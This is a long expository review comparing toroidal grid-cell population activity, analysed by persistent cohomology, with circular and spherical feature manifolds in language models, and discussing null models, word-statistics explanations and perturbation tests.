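This argument does not depend on connections between the cells. In *Evaluating State Space Discovery by Persistent Cohomology in the Spatial Representation System*, Kang, Xu and Morozov (2021) gave each simulated grid cell a fixed firing map and no connections, and still found the signature of a torus. About 20 idealised cells were enough. With realistic noise in the spikes, it took about 80, and Kang and colleagues expected that real recordings might need many more.

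### Counting holes

Researchers can't see a torus in six dimensions, so they detect it by counting holes. Kang and colleagues describe the standard procedure. For a given distance r, researchers draw a line between every two points that are at most r apart, then fill in every triangle whose corners are all joined (and likewise for tetrahedra and their equivalents in more dimensions). They repeat this as r increases from zero. Lines begin to link the points, and at some value of r they may close around an empty region, which triangles fill in at a larger value. Persistent cohomology records the distances at which each hole appears and disappears, called its birth and death, and a barcode shows each hole as a bar from birth to death. Long bars probably reflect the shape that the points came from, while short ones also arise from noise and uneven sampling.

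A zero-dimensional "hole" is a connected piece, a one-dimensional hole is a loop, and a two-dimensional hole is an enclosed cavity.

| Shape | Connected pieces | Loops | Cavities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sphere | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Torus | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The counts don't identify a shape uniquely. A sphere with two separate wire loops attached has one piece, two loops and one cavity, just as a torus does. To claim a torus, researchers also need to check how the loops fit together.

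### Six modules in three rats

In *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022) recorded from the entorhinal region of three rats with Neuropixels probes, which pick up hundreds of neurons at once. They identified six modules of 66 to 189 grid cells each. Some of these cells also respond to head direction, which could distort the torus, so the main analysis excluded those cells.

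Gardner and colleagues sampled the smoothed firing rates of a grid-cell module every 50 milliseconds while a rat foraged in a box 1.5 metres wide, and kept the 15,000 moments with the highest average activity. They reduced the data to six principal components, selected 1,200 representative points and computed the barcode. The torus was clearest with six components, and they say they needed a reduction of this kind to demonstrate it firmly.

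As a null model, Gardner and colleagues shifted each cell's spikes in time by a separate random amount and repeated the analysis 1,000 times. The shift keeps each cell's rhythm of firing but destroys coordination between cells. In all six modules, the four bars expected of a torus were longer than any bar of the same kind from the shuffled data. Uncoordinated firing is therefore very unlikely to explain the torus. But the shuffle also destroys the cells' shared relation to the rat's position, so the test can't distinguish an attractor from cells that merely have matching maps. They call their criterion a heuristic because the statistics of barcodes are not well established.

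For the further check, they used the two long-lived loops to assign a pair of angles to every moment of the recording. The two angles increased with the rat's position along directions 60° apart, as expected for a hexagonal grid. Most cells fired at a single place on the torus.

The rats also ran on an elevated track shaped like a wagon wheel, where the firing patterns of individual cells became less regular. The torus remained, and the cells mostly kept their places on it. Between the box and the track, a cell's preferred place on the torus moved by 31.5° on average, compared with 135.8° when the cells' identities were shuffled. In both environments, and in five of the six modules, position on the torus predicted a cell's firing better than the rat's physical position did. To avoid circularity, Gardner and colleagues left each cell out when estimating the torus position used to predict its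 firing. The grid's distortion therefore seems to lie in how physical space maps onto the torus, while the torus itself stays much the same.

The results from sleep were less uniform. The table lists them next to the scores that di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025), in *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, later gave to the waking activity of the same modules. The scores measure how closely a barcode resembles an idealised one with two dominant loops and one dominant cavity, on a scale from 0 (no resemblance) to 1. Gardner and colleagues recorded the R modules on two days, and the numbers for those modules come from the second day.

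| Module | Grid cells analysed | Loop score, awake | Cavity score, awake | Torus in REM sleep | Torus in slow-wave sleep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 111 | 0.78 | 0.83 | yes | no |
| R2 | 152 | 0.74 | 0.73 | yes | yes |
| R3 | 165 | 0.45 | 0.56 | yes | yes |
| Q1 | 94 | 0.74 | 0.71 | yes | yes |
| Q2 | 65 | 0.62 | 0.64 | yes | yes |
| S1 | 72 | 0.60 | 0.34 | no | no |

Gardner and colleagues suggest that S1 may have failed because it had too few cells, but Q2 had fewer and passed. S1 also had a weak cavity when the rat was awake, although S1 passed the shuffle test. R1's result is harder to explain this way, because R1 had the best waking scores in the table but showed no torus in slow-wave sleep.

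One difference is that R1 and S1 had the most "theta-modulated" cells, a class whose firing follows the theta rhythm (about 8 cycles per second) and which often also signals head direction. When Gardner and colleagues reran the slow-wave analysis on only the 69 "bursty" cells in R1, which tend to fire in rapid bursts, the torus reappeared. They separated out these cells only after the full module had shown no torus, which weakens the evidence, although they sorted the cells by spike timing in the box and not by anything related to the torus. The other two classes also kept their firing relationship to the bursty cells, since their slow-wave maps, made with position decoded from the bursty cells, still correlated with their waking maps at 0.74 and 0.80. A missing torus in the barcode therefore doesn't mean that the cells have stopped firing in their usual relation to one another, just as the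 missing loop in non-REM sleep didn't mean this for head-direction cells.

### Why persistence is better evidence than the shape

The main rivals to the attractor theory are feedforward models, in which each grid cell builds its hexagonal map from inputs tuned to places. These models can also produce a torus, but the two theories predict different things when the inputs change. In a feedforward model, two grid cells fire together because their inputs do. Place cells in the hippocampus change which of them fire together when the animal changes environment or falls asleep, so grid cells that depended on such inputs should change too. In an attractor model, connections within the module keep the relations between cells fixed. Gardner and colleagues found that these relations stayed fixed on the track and in sleep, and argue that only attractor models predict this.

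The argument is strong against the feedforward models proposed so far, but weaker against a module that copies a torus from somewhere else. The argument about the mammalian head-direction ring has the same gap. Gardner and colleagues also allow that feedforward mechanisms may operate alongside the attractor.

Later recordings extend the evidence to other conditions. Di Sarra and colleagues point out that running around the circles in the wagon-wheel track might add loops to the barcode. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* reports a torus in head-fixed mice running on a wheel, a one-dimensional behaviour that can't supply a second loop. Changing the contrast of the virtual track, or how far it moved for each turn of the wheel, shifted the alignment between the torus and the track but left the torus intact. In *Slow synaptic plasticity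 from the hippocampus underlies gradual mapping and fragmentation of novel spaces by grid cells*, correlations between cells of the same module stayed the same while the animals learned a new environment, even though different firing fields of a single cell moved by different amounts.

The torus also seems to appear very early in life. Gardner and colleagues had suggested that feedforward inputs might be the main cause of grid-like firing in young animals, before the recurrent connections mature. But *Toroidal topology of grid-cell activity precedes spatial navigation during development* (Guardamagna, Hermansen and colleagues, 2026) reports a torus before rats start to navigate. According to a seminar abstract from the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, the recordings came from sleeping pups as young as eight days. If the torus exists before the animal has explored anything, the cells' relations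 to one another can't come from exploration.

Even if the module is an attractor, the torus doesn't reveal how the cells connect. Benas, Fernandez and Kropff (2024), in *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor*, simulated grid cells that learned from place-like inputs and also had fixed connections among themselves. With torus-shaped connections, 76 of 100 simulations had the hole counts of a torus. With connections arranged in a ring, 82 did. Without these connections, the cells' grids no longer lined up, and the activity formed a sheet with an edge. In this model, the torus depended on recurrent connections, but finding one did little to distinguish torus-shaped connections from a ring.

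### How oscillations affect the measured torus

Hexagonal maps are not enough to produce the torus. di Sarra and colleagues showed this by moving every recorded spike in time by a random amount. With a typical shift of 125 milliseconds, the scores for module R3 on the first day fell only slightly, from 0.79 and 0.80 to 0.73 and 0.75. With larger shifts, the torus collapsed. The critical shift ranged from 103 to 484 milliseconds across modules, and shifts somewhat above it still had little effect on how hexagonal the maps were. A rat takes several seconds to get from one firing field to the next, so it isn't surprising that the maps survived.

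The critical shifts are close to the periods of two brain rhythms, theta (about 125 milliseconds) and eta (about 250). To test whether rhythms could matter, di Sarra and colleagues simulated 75 unconnected cells with hexagonal maps and random spikes. When they made all the firing rates rise and fall together at these rhythms, the barcodes looked like the real ones. Without the rhythms, the scores were lower and varied more from run to run. Adding the rhythms also made the torus detectable in irregular grids, with firing fields displaced by up to 10 or 15% of the grid spacing.

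Part of the explanation is the choice of moments to analyse. Like Gardner and colleagues, di Sarra and colleagues kept the moments with the highest activity. In a population with a shared rhythm, these tend to fall at the peaks of that rhythm, when many cells fire strongly and the pattern across cells is more regular. Without a rhythm, the most active moments are often those when individual cells happened to fire more than usual, so the selection picks out noise. Choosing moments at random made the torus much weaker in the real data and in the simulations with rhythms, but stronger in the simulations without them. This may be why Kang and colleagues found the torus in simulated cells that had no rhythm. They selected time points differently and counted only the loops when measuring success.

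Di Sarra and colleagues conclude that their results fit feedforward models better than models in which an attractor tracks position by adding up movements. Their simulations show that a torus in a foraging rat does not prove recurrent wiring. However, they built the matching hexagonal maps into the model, so the rhythm only made an existing torus easier to measure. They also analysed only the recordings from the box. Their simulated cells fire according to where the rat is, so the model doesn't apply to sleep, when the rat stays in one place. In slow-wave sleep, which Gardner and colleagues identified partly by its weak theta rhythm, four modules still had a torus. The evidence from the torus's persistence in sleep is therefore largely unaffected, although other rhythms occur during sleep and nobody seems to have repeated the jitter test there.

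### No one has yet pushed activity around the torus

In the laser experiment in flies, stimulation moved the bump to a new position, and it stayed there. The equivalent for grid cells would be to stimulate cells that share a phase and see whether the whole module's activity moves to the matching position on the torus and stays there. As of late 2026, no published experiment appears to have done this.

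The nearest attempt tests the connections between grid cells. *All-optical interrogation of functional connectivity in grid cell networks* (De Jong, Vale and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for identifying grid cells in a freely moving mouse, finding the same cells again under a second microscope, and activating chosen ones with light while recording the others. In preliminary results from the same institute, presented in the 2026 conference poster *Phase-dependence of functional connectivity in grid cell networks*, stimulating a grid cell tended to excite cells with similar phases and inhibit cells with different phases, as many attractor models require.

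The poster reports a different result in the parasubiculum, where stimulating cells tuned to direction inhibited the others regardless of their preferred directions. The ring in that region may therefore come from elsewhere.

Lepperød et al. (2021) used light to drive the input that helps to generate the theta rhythm. This changed when grid cells fired but left their spatial patterns in place. The experiment resembles the jitter analysis, but carried out in a living animal. A barcode computed from recordings like these would be a good test of whether the measured torus depends on the rhythm.

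### What a loop through seven points can show

Barcodes work for grid cells because a rat passes through thousands of positions, which cover the torus densely. The weekday ring usually consists of seven centroids. If seven points are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, neighbouring points are 2 sin(π/7) ≈ 0.87 apart, so under the same procedure a loop is born when r reaches 0.87. At r = 1.56, lines also join points two steps apart, and triangles start to fill the region near the edge. None of them covers the centre, because any triangle around the centre has at least one side that spans three steps. Those sides are 1.95 long, so the loop dies at r = 1.95.

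If thousands of points cover the circle instead, the loop is born near zero and dies near 1.73, the side length of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. Both barcodes have one long bar for a loop.

| Points on a circle of radius 1 | Loop born at | Loop dies at |
|---|---|---|
| 7, like weekdays | 0.87 | 1.95 |
| 12, like months | 0.52 | 1.73 |
| Thousands | near 0 | near 1.73 |

A long bar from seven centroids therefore can't show that any activations lie on the arcs between them. It does count against the alternative that the centroids are equidistant, since equidistant points would all join at the same moment and never form a loop. The barcode also doesn't depend on labels. A ring with Thursday between Monday and Sunday would give the same bar as one in calendar order, so the check by Gupta and colleagues that the shortest tour follows the calendar adds evidence about the order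 of the days.

Computing the barcode from individual activations would make the birth distance informative, because for points on a circle the loop is born at the width of the largest gap. But widely scattered activations could fill a gap without representing any time between two days, so we would need other evidence to tell whether the arcs of the weekday ring are really occupied.

Persistence across conditions is also harder to interpret in a language model. Sleep removed the sensory input that might have kept the grid cells' activity on the torus. Changing the rest of a prompt about Monday still leaves the token "Monday" in the input, so a ring at that token's position may persist simply because the token does.

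### Comparing candidate shapes

With labelled data, researchers can test which of several shapes fits best without counting holes. Supervised multi-dimensional scaling, the method of Tiblias and colleagues, describes each candidate shape by the distances it implies between values of the concept. For dates on a circle, the distance between two dates is 2 sin(πδ), where δ is the fraction of the year between them, taking the shorter way round. For a line, the distance is the difference between the two values, and for clusters it is 0 within a category and 1 between categories.

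The method then looks for a linear map W from activations x to a few dimensions (usually three) in which the distances match. Its measure of error on held-out points is the stress,

S = Σ (‖Wx_i − Wx_j‖ − d_ij)² / Σ d_ij²

where d_ij is the distance that the candidate shape implies for points i and j, and the sums run over all pairs. Low stress means a good fit, and the authors report it as −log S, so that higher scores are better.

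The prompts described three people doing something at different times and then asked a question. When the question was who acted first, the activations at the end of the prompt arranged the dates in a circle. When it was who was born in spring, the same kinds of dates formed clusters. Durations usually lay on a logarithmic line, although this may be because the labels were logarithmically spaced to begin with. As a control, randomising the labels for a task that combined starting dates with durations lowered the score for Llama 3.2 3B from 2.17 to 0.47, so the method doesn't simply find whatever shape it is used to look for.

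It was much worse at telling the plausible shapes apart. Their scores were often so close that Tiblias and colleagues had to resample the data 500 times to get a clear winner. They consider the possibility that no single shape is right, and that models keep several at once and use different ones in different contexts.

A linear map can also produce a good fit to a circle when the activations themselves do not form one. Suppose the seven weekdays were equally far apart in activation space. A linear map can send seven such points anywhere, including to the corners of a heptagon in calendar order, and new sentences about the same days would land near the same corners. The stress for a circle would be low even though the original points were not arranged in a circle. Testing on held-out data can reveal this problem only if the data include values of the concept that were not used to fit the map.

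Tiblias and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the subspaces they found. They added random noise to the activations at the date or time in the first layer of Llama 3.2 3B, on the three tasks where the model was most accurate. Noise confined to the fitted subspace lowered accuracy, even when that subspace had only two dimensions. The same noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect.

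This is good evidence that the subspace carries information the model needs, but weak evidence about the shape. The noise pushes activations both along the curve and off it, and any subspace that carried the date would probably do better than a random one. A subspace fitted to the wrong shape would be a fairer comparison. Accuracy was also higher where the shapes fitted better (a rank correlation of 0.51), but only among the three Llama models that performed above chance, and the correlation could arise if better models had both higher accuracy and better-fitting shapes.

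### A sphere for the night sky

Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, left out whole values of a concept. They put each of 188 objects (85 bright stars, the 88 constellations and 15 others, such as galaxies) into 25 prompts about its neighbours, such as "on the celestial sphere X is near". In seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters, they reduced the last token's activation to the top few principal components. For each object in turn, they fitted a linear map from these components to positions on a sphere using only the other 187 objects, then predicted the position of the one left out.

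If a model had stored the objects as unrelated points, this prediction would fail. It worked in six of the seven models. The highest share of variance explained in each ranged from 65 to 85%, and the lowest median error from 12° to 21°, compared with 90° for random guesses. The map is still coarse, since these errors are similar to the spacing of 188 objects spread evenly over the sky, which is about 15°.

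The more interesting control compared the sphere with a flat map. Astronomers give positions in two coordinates like longitude and latitude, and a model might have learned those numbers from text. Two stars on either side of the line where the longitude jumps from 360° to 0° are neighbours on a sphere but at opposite edges of a flat map. Berdnikov and Liokumovich modelled the squared distances between the objects' activations as a weighted sum of the squared differences in each coordinate of the sphere and the flat map. Latitude is almost the same as one of the sphere's three coordinates, so the data couldn't separate those two, and they set both aside. Of the remaining coordinates, the sphere's kept a strong weight, while the weight on the flat map's longitude was zero or negative.

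This control is more informative than a shuffle because the flat map is a plausible alternative that makes a different prediction. The paper also looked for a true three-dimensional map of space, but a star's distance from the centre of the fitted sphere had no consistent relation to its real distance from Earth. Distance from the centre depended more on whether the object was a star or a constellation.

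Berdnikov and Liokumovich believe this is the first curved feature manifold of more than one dimension that doesn't break down into one-dimensional parts. Tiblias and colleagues had also found that a sphere was the best shape for the world's cities, though by a modest margin (2.29 against 2.12 for the next candidate in Llama 3.2 3B).

The sky sphere is fragile by the standard that Gardner and colleagues set with grid cells. With general prompts about the same objects, such as who discovered them, the signal fell almost to zero in the top eight components and was weak even in the top 32. So models may assemble the sphere in response to prompts about neighbours in the sky. Berdnikov and Liokumovich did not intervene on the activations either, so it isn't known whether the models use the sphere.

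There is some reason to doubt that the models need the sphere. When asked directly for coordinates, the models that reason before answering placed most of the stars and other non-constellation objects within 1°, far more accurately than the sphere would allow. One of these models was gpt-oss-120b, in which the sphere was hardly detectable.

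## Circles that arise from data statistics or from the analysis

A circle can be real and reproducible even if the network never uses it in computation. One reason to expect a circle for weekdays and months is that PCA tends to produce one when concepts closer together in a cycle are more similar, and the words for months already show this pattern in ordinary text.

### Why cyclic similarity gives a circle

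Suppose the similarity (inner product) between the centroids of two days of the week is a value c_d that depends only on d, the number of days between them the shorter way round. With the days in order, the 7 × 7 matrix of these similarities is then circulant, meaning that each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front.

The eigenvectors of a circulant matrix are sines and cosines. To see why, number the days j = 0 to 6, take the vector with entries cos(θj), where θ = 2πk/7 for some whole number k, and multiply it by the matrix. The result for day i includes two days at each distance d, one on either side, and together they contribute

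c_d [cos(θ(i + d)) + cos(θ(i − d))] = 2c_d cos(θd) · cos(θi)

Every distance contributes the same factor cos(θi), so the result is the original vector multiplied by

λ_k = c_0 + 2c_1 cos(2πk/7) + 2c_2 cos(4πk/7) + 2c_3 cos(6πk/7)

The vector with entries sin(θj) has the same eigenvalue. For k = 0 the vector is constant, and PCA removes it by centring the data (subtracting the average of the seven points). That leaves three pairs of components. Pair k places day j at

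√(2λ_k/7) · (cos(2πkj/7), sin(2πkj/7))

which puts the seven days at even spacing around a circle. The plot of the first two components shows whichever pair has the largest eigenvalue.

For example, the similarity could be 1 between a day and itself, 0.6 between neighbouring days, 0.3 between days two apart, and 0.1 between days three apart.

| Pair | Eigenvalue | Share of variance after centring | Angle between consecutive days |
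|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 1.43 | 72% | 1/7 of a turn |
| k = 2 | 0.32 | 16% | 2/7 of a turn |
| k = 3 | 0.25 | 12% | 3/7 of a turn |

The first two components account for 72% of the variance and show the days in calendar order. The third component belongs to the second pair, which completes two cycles per week, so it makes the loop bend up and down as it does in Mistral 7B. If all seven days were equally similar to one another, each pair would account for a third of the variance and the choice of plane in PCA would be arbitrary.

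The order of the days depends on which of them are most similar. If the similarities were 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6 at distances of one, two and three days, the second pair would be the largest, with the same 72%, and the plot would show an equally neat circle with Monday between Thursday and Friday. Calendar order therefore requires nearby days to be more similar than distant ones, but it doesn't require the network to do anything with the days.

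### Predicting the circle from word counts

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the similarities to how often words appear near each other. They began with word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector, whatever the sentence. Let P_ij be the probability of finding words i and j within 16 words of each other, with closer pairs counting for more, and let P_i and P_j be the words' overall frequencies. The normalised co-occurrence is

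M_ij = 2(P_ij − P_i P_j) / (P_ij + P_i P_j)

The entry of M for two words is zero if they appear together as often as chance predicts, and positive if they do so more often. Embedding algorithms such as word2vec learn vectors whose inner products approximate M. If the entry for two months depends only on the interval between them, the derivation above applies and the months form a circle.

In English Wikipedia, the co-occurrence of two months does depend mostly on the interval, and it falls roughly exponentially as the interval grows. Karkada and colleagues fitted the rate of this decline to the word counts and used it to predict the shape of the embeddings. For an exponential decline, the n-th pair of waves should have amplitude

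a_n = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²))

where σ is the interval over which co-occurrence declines, in units of half a year. When σ is large, the n-th pair carries about 1/n² as much variance as the first, so a plot of two components shows the circle and leaves out the faster waves. Years of history don't wrap around, so the theory predicts an open curve for them, again made of waves.

The predicted shapes agreed well with embeddings trained on Wikipedia and with activations in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The theory usually predicted the relative sizes of the waves correctly but not their absolute scale. This comparison is a stronger test than fitting a circle to the activations, because the rate was fitted to the text.

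Irregularities in the text also showed up in the geometry. The curve for years had kinks around the two world wars, which many Wikipedia articles discuss. "May" lay off the circle in the word embeddings because it is also a verb. In Gemma, it stayed off the circle when the prompt was the word alone, but moved towards it through the layers when the prompt began "The month of the year is". So the transformer contributes something to the circle that word counts alone don't, although in this case it is disambiguating the word rather than calculating with months.

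Karkada and colleagues then removed the co-occurrences between months by setting those entries of M to zero. In embeddings with 1,000 dimensions, the months still formed a circle in the right order. They attribute this to the many other words that are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse, so these words determine the months' positions. Ten seasonal words were enough to restore the order in a small test. The number words "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, did not restore it.

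They also give a mathematical reason. If N words share a seasonal pattern, the leading eigenvalues and the gaps between them grow in proportion to N, while pairs of months account for only 144 entries of the matrix. So when N is large, changing those entries hardly affects the leading eigenvectors. A control that deletes every sentence mentioning two months would therefore probably not remove the circle.

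The experiment changed only the word embeddings. The evidence for Gemma is the match between predicted and observed shapes. The proofs don't cover transformers. A direct test would be to train language models on altered text.

The theory also explains why a linear readout can recover quantities such as years and latitudes. A few slow waves can approximate a straight line, so the leading components are enough to recover the year fairly well. Word statistics alone should therefore make it possible to read dates and places from a model this way.

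### Bends and distances along the curve

Modell and colleagues proposed that extra bends in a curve help the next layer compute more functions of the value. The statistical account explains the bends without any such benefit, as higher-frequency waves in the similarity matrix. The Wikipedia embeddings also have these bends, although no later layer uses those embeddings. Both explanations could be true of a language model, but the bends alone are not evidence for the functional one.

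Modell and colleagues also predict that lengths along the manifold are proportional to distances between values of the concept. They assume that the cosine similarity between the directions for two nearby values is a decreasing function g of d², where d is the distance between the values. The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, which for nearby values is about −2g′(0)·d². A small step in the concept therefore produces a step about √(−2g′(0)) times as long in the representation. Because this factor is constant, adding up small steps gives lengths proportional to distances in the concept.

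To test this, they estimated lengths along the manifold by adding up short steps between neighbouring points. For dates of the year in an OpenAI text-embedding model, these lengths had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of days between the dates. For colours, the lengths matched distances around the colour wheel less closely.

For the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 small, the order along the curve was almost perfect (a rank correlation above 0.99), but recent years were too far apart. Modell and colleagues then placed the years on a scale of log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release, and the correlation with distance along the curve rose to 0.99. They chose this scale after the first one failed, so although it fits the data well, it still needs a test on another model. It also conflicts with the symmetry assumed by Karkada and colleagues, in which the distance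 between two years depends only on the gap between them. Text may distinguish recent years more finely, in which case the uneven spacing would also come from data statistics.

### Circles that depend on compression

The circle appears for a slightly different reason in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026). The paper is about superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not all perpendicular, so active features interfere with each other. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) treated this interference mainly as noise that the network must suppress, though it also reported that correlated features sometimes merge, much as they would under PCA.

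Prieto and colleagues trained an autoencoder on passages from Wikipedia. The input f had 10,000 entries, one for each of the most common words (leaving out words like "the"), set to 1 if the word appeared in the passage and 0 otherwise. The network compressed this list to m numbers and rebuilt word i as

ReLU(‖w_i‖² f_i + Σ ⟨w_i, w_j⟩ f_j + b_i)

where w_i is the direction for word i, the sum runs over the other words, b_i is a constant and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. If the directions for "December" and "Christmas" are similar, the presence of "December" raises the estimate for "Christmas", which is usually correct. The interference is helpful in this case.

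PCA on the raw word lists gives a circle of months without any trained network. With m = 1,000, the autoencoder's directions for the months form the same circle. The autoencoder was trained only to reconstruct the word lists, which requires no calendar arithmetic.

The circle disappeared when the network had more dimensions. In a simpler version with 12 artificial features and cyclic correlations, the autoencoder arranged the features in a circle when it had fewer than 6 dimensions. With 6 to 10 dimensions it arranged them in opposite pairs, and with 12 it made them all perpendicular. In the Wikipedia version, the months also became nearly perpendicular as the number of dimensions grew, while the Roman numerals from I to X stayed in an ordered arrangement.

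Karkada and colleagues' theory predicts that the circle remains even when the embeddings have as many dimensions as there are words, because they have to reproduce the co-occurrences. An autoencoder, by contrast, has to identify exactly which words are present, so it separates them when it has enough dimensions. Language models have to do some of both, but they have far fewer dimensions than words. Gemma 2 2B, for example, has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and activations with 2,304 entries. A circle in such a model is therefore unsurprising under either account.

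### Circles that arise without correlations

Some circles can't come from co-occurrence. Prieto and colleagues trained one network on modular addition and another to give the direction from one US city to another (Seattle is north-west of Denver, for instance). Each pair of numbers or cities appeared only once, so no two of them were correlated in the data. The first network still developed circles, and the second developed a map of the cities.

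Prieto and colleagues call these value-coding features, meaning features that linearly encode a quantity such as a coordinate or the sine of an angle. They contrast them with presence-coding features, which indicate only whether something (such as the word "January") is present. To check that the networks relied on the values, they replaced one part of the embedding with its average, either the value-coding part or the rest.

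| What the network kept | Accuracy on city directions | Accuracy on modular addition |
|---|---|---|
| The whole embedding | 97.9% | 100% |
| Only the value-coding part | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| Everything except the value-coding part | 22.4% | 3.1% |

The value-coding part made up less than a tenth of the dimensions. These results are good evidence that the two networks use the quantities that make up the circle and the map.

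Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether any neat arrangement matches the correlations in the data. If it doesn't, as in these two networks, the task probably produced it. If it does, they take the arrangement to be a by-product of superposition. This second inference is weaker for language models, because the weeks and years people write about are cyclic and so is the arithmetic people do with them. A ring that a model learned for arithmetic could therefore match the co-occurrences just as well. Prieto and colleagues leave such mixed cases to future work.

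### Waves produced by the analysis

The circle of months is present in the centroids, and PCA only displays it, but PCA can also display patterns that no part of the data contains. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, discuss a demonstration by Maxwell Shinn that PCA produces oscillating components from signals that are merely smooth or shifted in time. For example, a hundred recordings might each contain one brief rise in activity at a different moment. None of them oscillates, but the covariance between two moments depends mainly on the time between them, so the leading components are again waves. Plotting one component against another gives a smooth curve that is tempting to interpret.

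Dyer and Kording stress that very different datasets can have the same principal components. This applies to the faster waves in a weekday ring. In the seven-day example, the second pair of components goes round twice a week, but this does not show that the model has a feature for a cycle of three and a half days. The same caution applies to curves for quantities that change smoothly, such as years or character counts.

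### How neuroscientists build null models

Neuroscientists have long argued over a similar pattern in the motor cortex. While an animal reaches, population activity appears to rotate in certain planes. One interpretation is that the cortex works as a dynamical system, in which the population's present state drives the next. Researchers find these planes with jPCA, a method related to PCA and used to identify rotation. *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System* reports that jPCA alone can't distinguish the dynamical model from one in which neurons simply encode the movement with various delays.

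Elsayed and Cunningham (2017), in *Structure in neural population recordings*, asked whether such patterns are by-products of simpler features of the data. *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex* explains why ordinary shuffling can't answer this. Shuffling across time preserves the correlations between neurons but destroys smoothness, while shuffling across task conditions does the opposite. Real data could show stronger patterns than either shuffle just because they have both properties.

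Elsayed and Cunningham's method starts from a table of activity by time, neuron and condition. The researcher computes the averages and the covariances between moments, between neurons and between conditions. The researcher then draws artificial datasets from the probability distribution with the greatest entropy (the least additional structure) among those that match these averages and covariances, as *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex* describes. The researcher runs the same analysis on the real data and on, say, 1,000 artificial datasets. A pattern counts as new only if it is stronger in the real data than in the artificial datasets.

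*Towards a new approach to reveal dynamical organization of the brain* describes a simpler alternative for individual time series, which is to break a signal into waves, scramble their phases and add the waves back together. This keeps the signal's smoothness but destroys other structure. Scrambling all the signals in the same way also preserves the correlations between them.

Passing such a test does not establish what causes the rotations. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* compared recordings with Elsayed and Cunningham's null model. The rotations were significant in the full population of neurons, but not when the researchers reduced the number of neurons to match the smaller number of muscle and movement signals. The rotations also fit a controller that responds to feedback, so they need not come from the cortex alone.

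### Null models for a transformer

For the weekday ring, prompt wordings would replace times in the table, entries of the activation would replace neurons, and days would replace conditions. Elsayed and Cunningham's method would then preserve the covariances between days. Those covariances produce the circle in the derivation above, so the artificial datasets would have circles too. By this standard, the ring is an expected consequence of simpler features, however clear and repeatable it is.

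Weaker controls are still useful for ruling out particular explanations.

| Control | What it preserves | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled day labels | the activations | any link between an activation and its day |
| Artificial centroids with similarities predicted from word counts | the word statistics | anything else the model has learned about the days |
| Static word embeddings | the word statistics of real text | context and all processing by layers |
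| Untrained network | tokens, prompts and architecture | everything learned from text |

Shuffling the labels across prompts is the easiest control to pass. It resembles the random shifts of spike trains in the grid-cell study, and a ring that passes it shows only that the activations are related to the day.

An untrained network is most useful as a baseline for years and numbers. Gemma splits years into digits, so its activations for 1735, 1835 and 1935 resemble one another. When Karkada and colleagues studied US states, the strongest component in Gemma separated two-token names, such as "New York", from the rest, and they left it out. Patterns like these may well appear with random weights. Single-token weekdays share no tokens, so an untrained network would probably place them at roughly equal distances from one another, and we would learn little from a trained model beating it.

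Static embeddings are a more demanding control because they contain everything that pairwise word statistics provide. The circle of months does not pass this control, since it also appears in Wikipedia embeddings. The most informative test would therefore compare the model's circle with the shape predicted from word counts, to see what the counts leave unexplained. Seasonal words could serve as a further control. "Ski" and "beach" have a place in the yearly cycle, but people rarely do month arithmetic with them. If a model places such words on the circle as precisely as the months, arithmetic is not needed to explain their position.

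### Origin and use

A model can still use a circle that originates in word statistics. Karkada and colleagues say that representations matter because models exploit their geometry, and they cite Engels and colleagues' work on modular arithmetic as an example. They also point to evidence that language models learn simple correlations between tokens before more complicated ones. A circle could therefore form early in training for statistical reasons, and the model could later learn to calculate with it. Even in Prieto and colleagues' autoencoder, the circle is useful because it helps store many correlated words in few dimensions.

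If word statistics would produce a ring whether or not the model computes with it, finding the ring should hardly change the estimate of whether it does. GPT-2, for example, has the ring but doesn't do the computation, and there is further evidence of circles that models don't use.

Anyone who claims that the model computes with the ring therefore needs a result that word statistics would not predict. This could be a ring for an invented cycle whose members never appear together in the training text, or a departure from the predicted shape that makes the model's arithmetic more accurate. A claim that the model ignores the ring also needs evidence beyond the ring's statistical origin.

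## Perturbing activity along a manifold and away from it

Recordings show where activity goes by itself, but researchers have to move it to learn what keeps it there or what depends on it. An on-manifold perturbation moves activity along the manifold, as the laser did when it shifted the fly's bump to a new angle, while an off-manifold perturbation moves activity away from the manifold. In a continuous attractor, a displacement along the manifold persists and a displacement away from it decays. Researchers need to test both because one of these results is also expected under other mechanisms.

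| What maintains the activity | After a push along the manifold | After a push off the manifold |
|---|---|---|
| Connections that form a continuous attractor | stays at the new position | returns to the manifold |
| Input copied from another region | returns to the old position | returns to the manifold |
| Each cell's own memory | stays at the new position | stays off the manifold |

### A line attractor in the mouse hypothalamus

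Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) tried both kinds of push in mice in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*. As far as they knew, nobody had directly perturbed individual neurons of a continuous attractor in a living mammal before. They studied neurons in the ventromedial hypothalamus that help control aggression. The team's earlier recordings suggested that these neurons form a line attractor, which is like a ring attractor except its stable states form an open line. Position on the line would represent how aggressive the mouse is, and the attractor would let this state outlast whatever provoked it.

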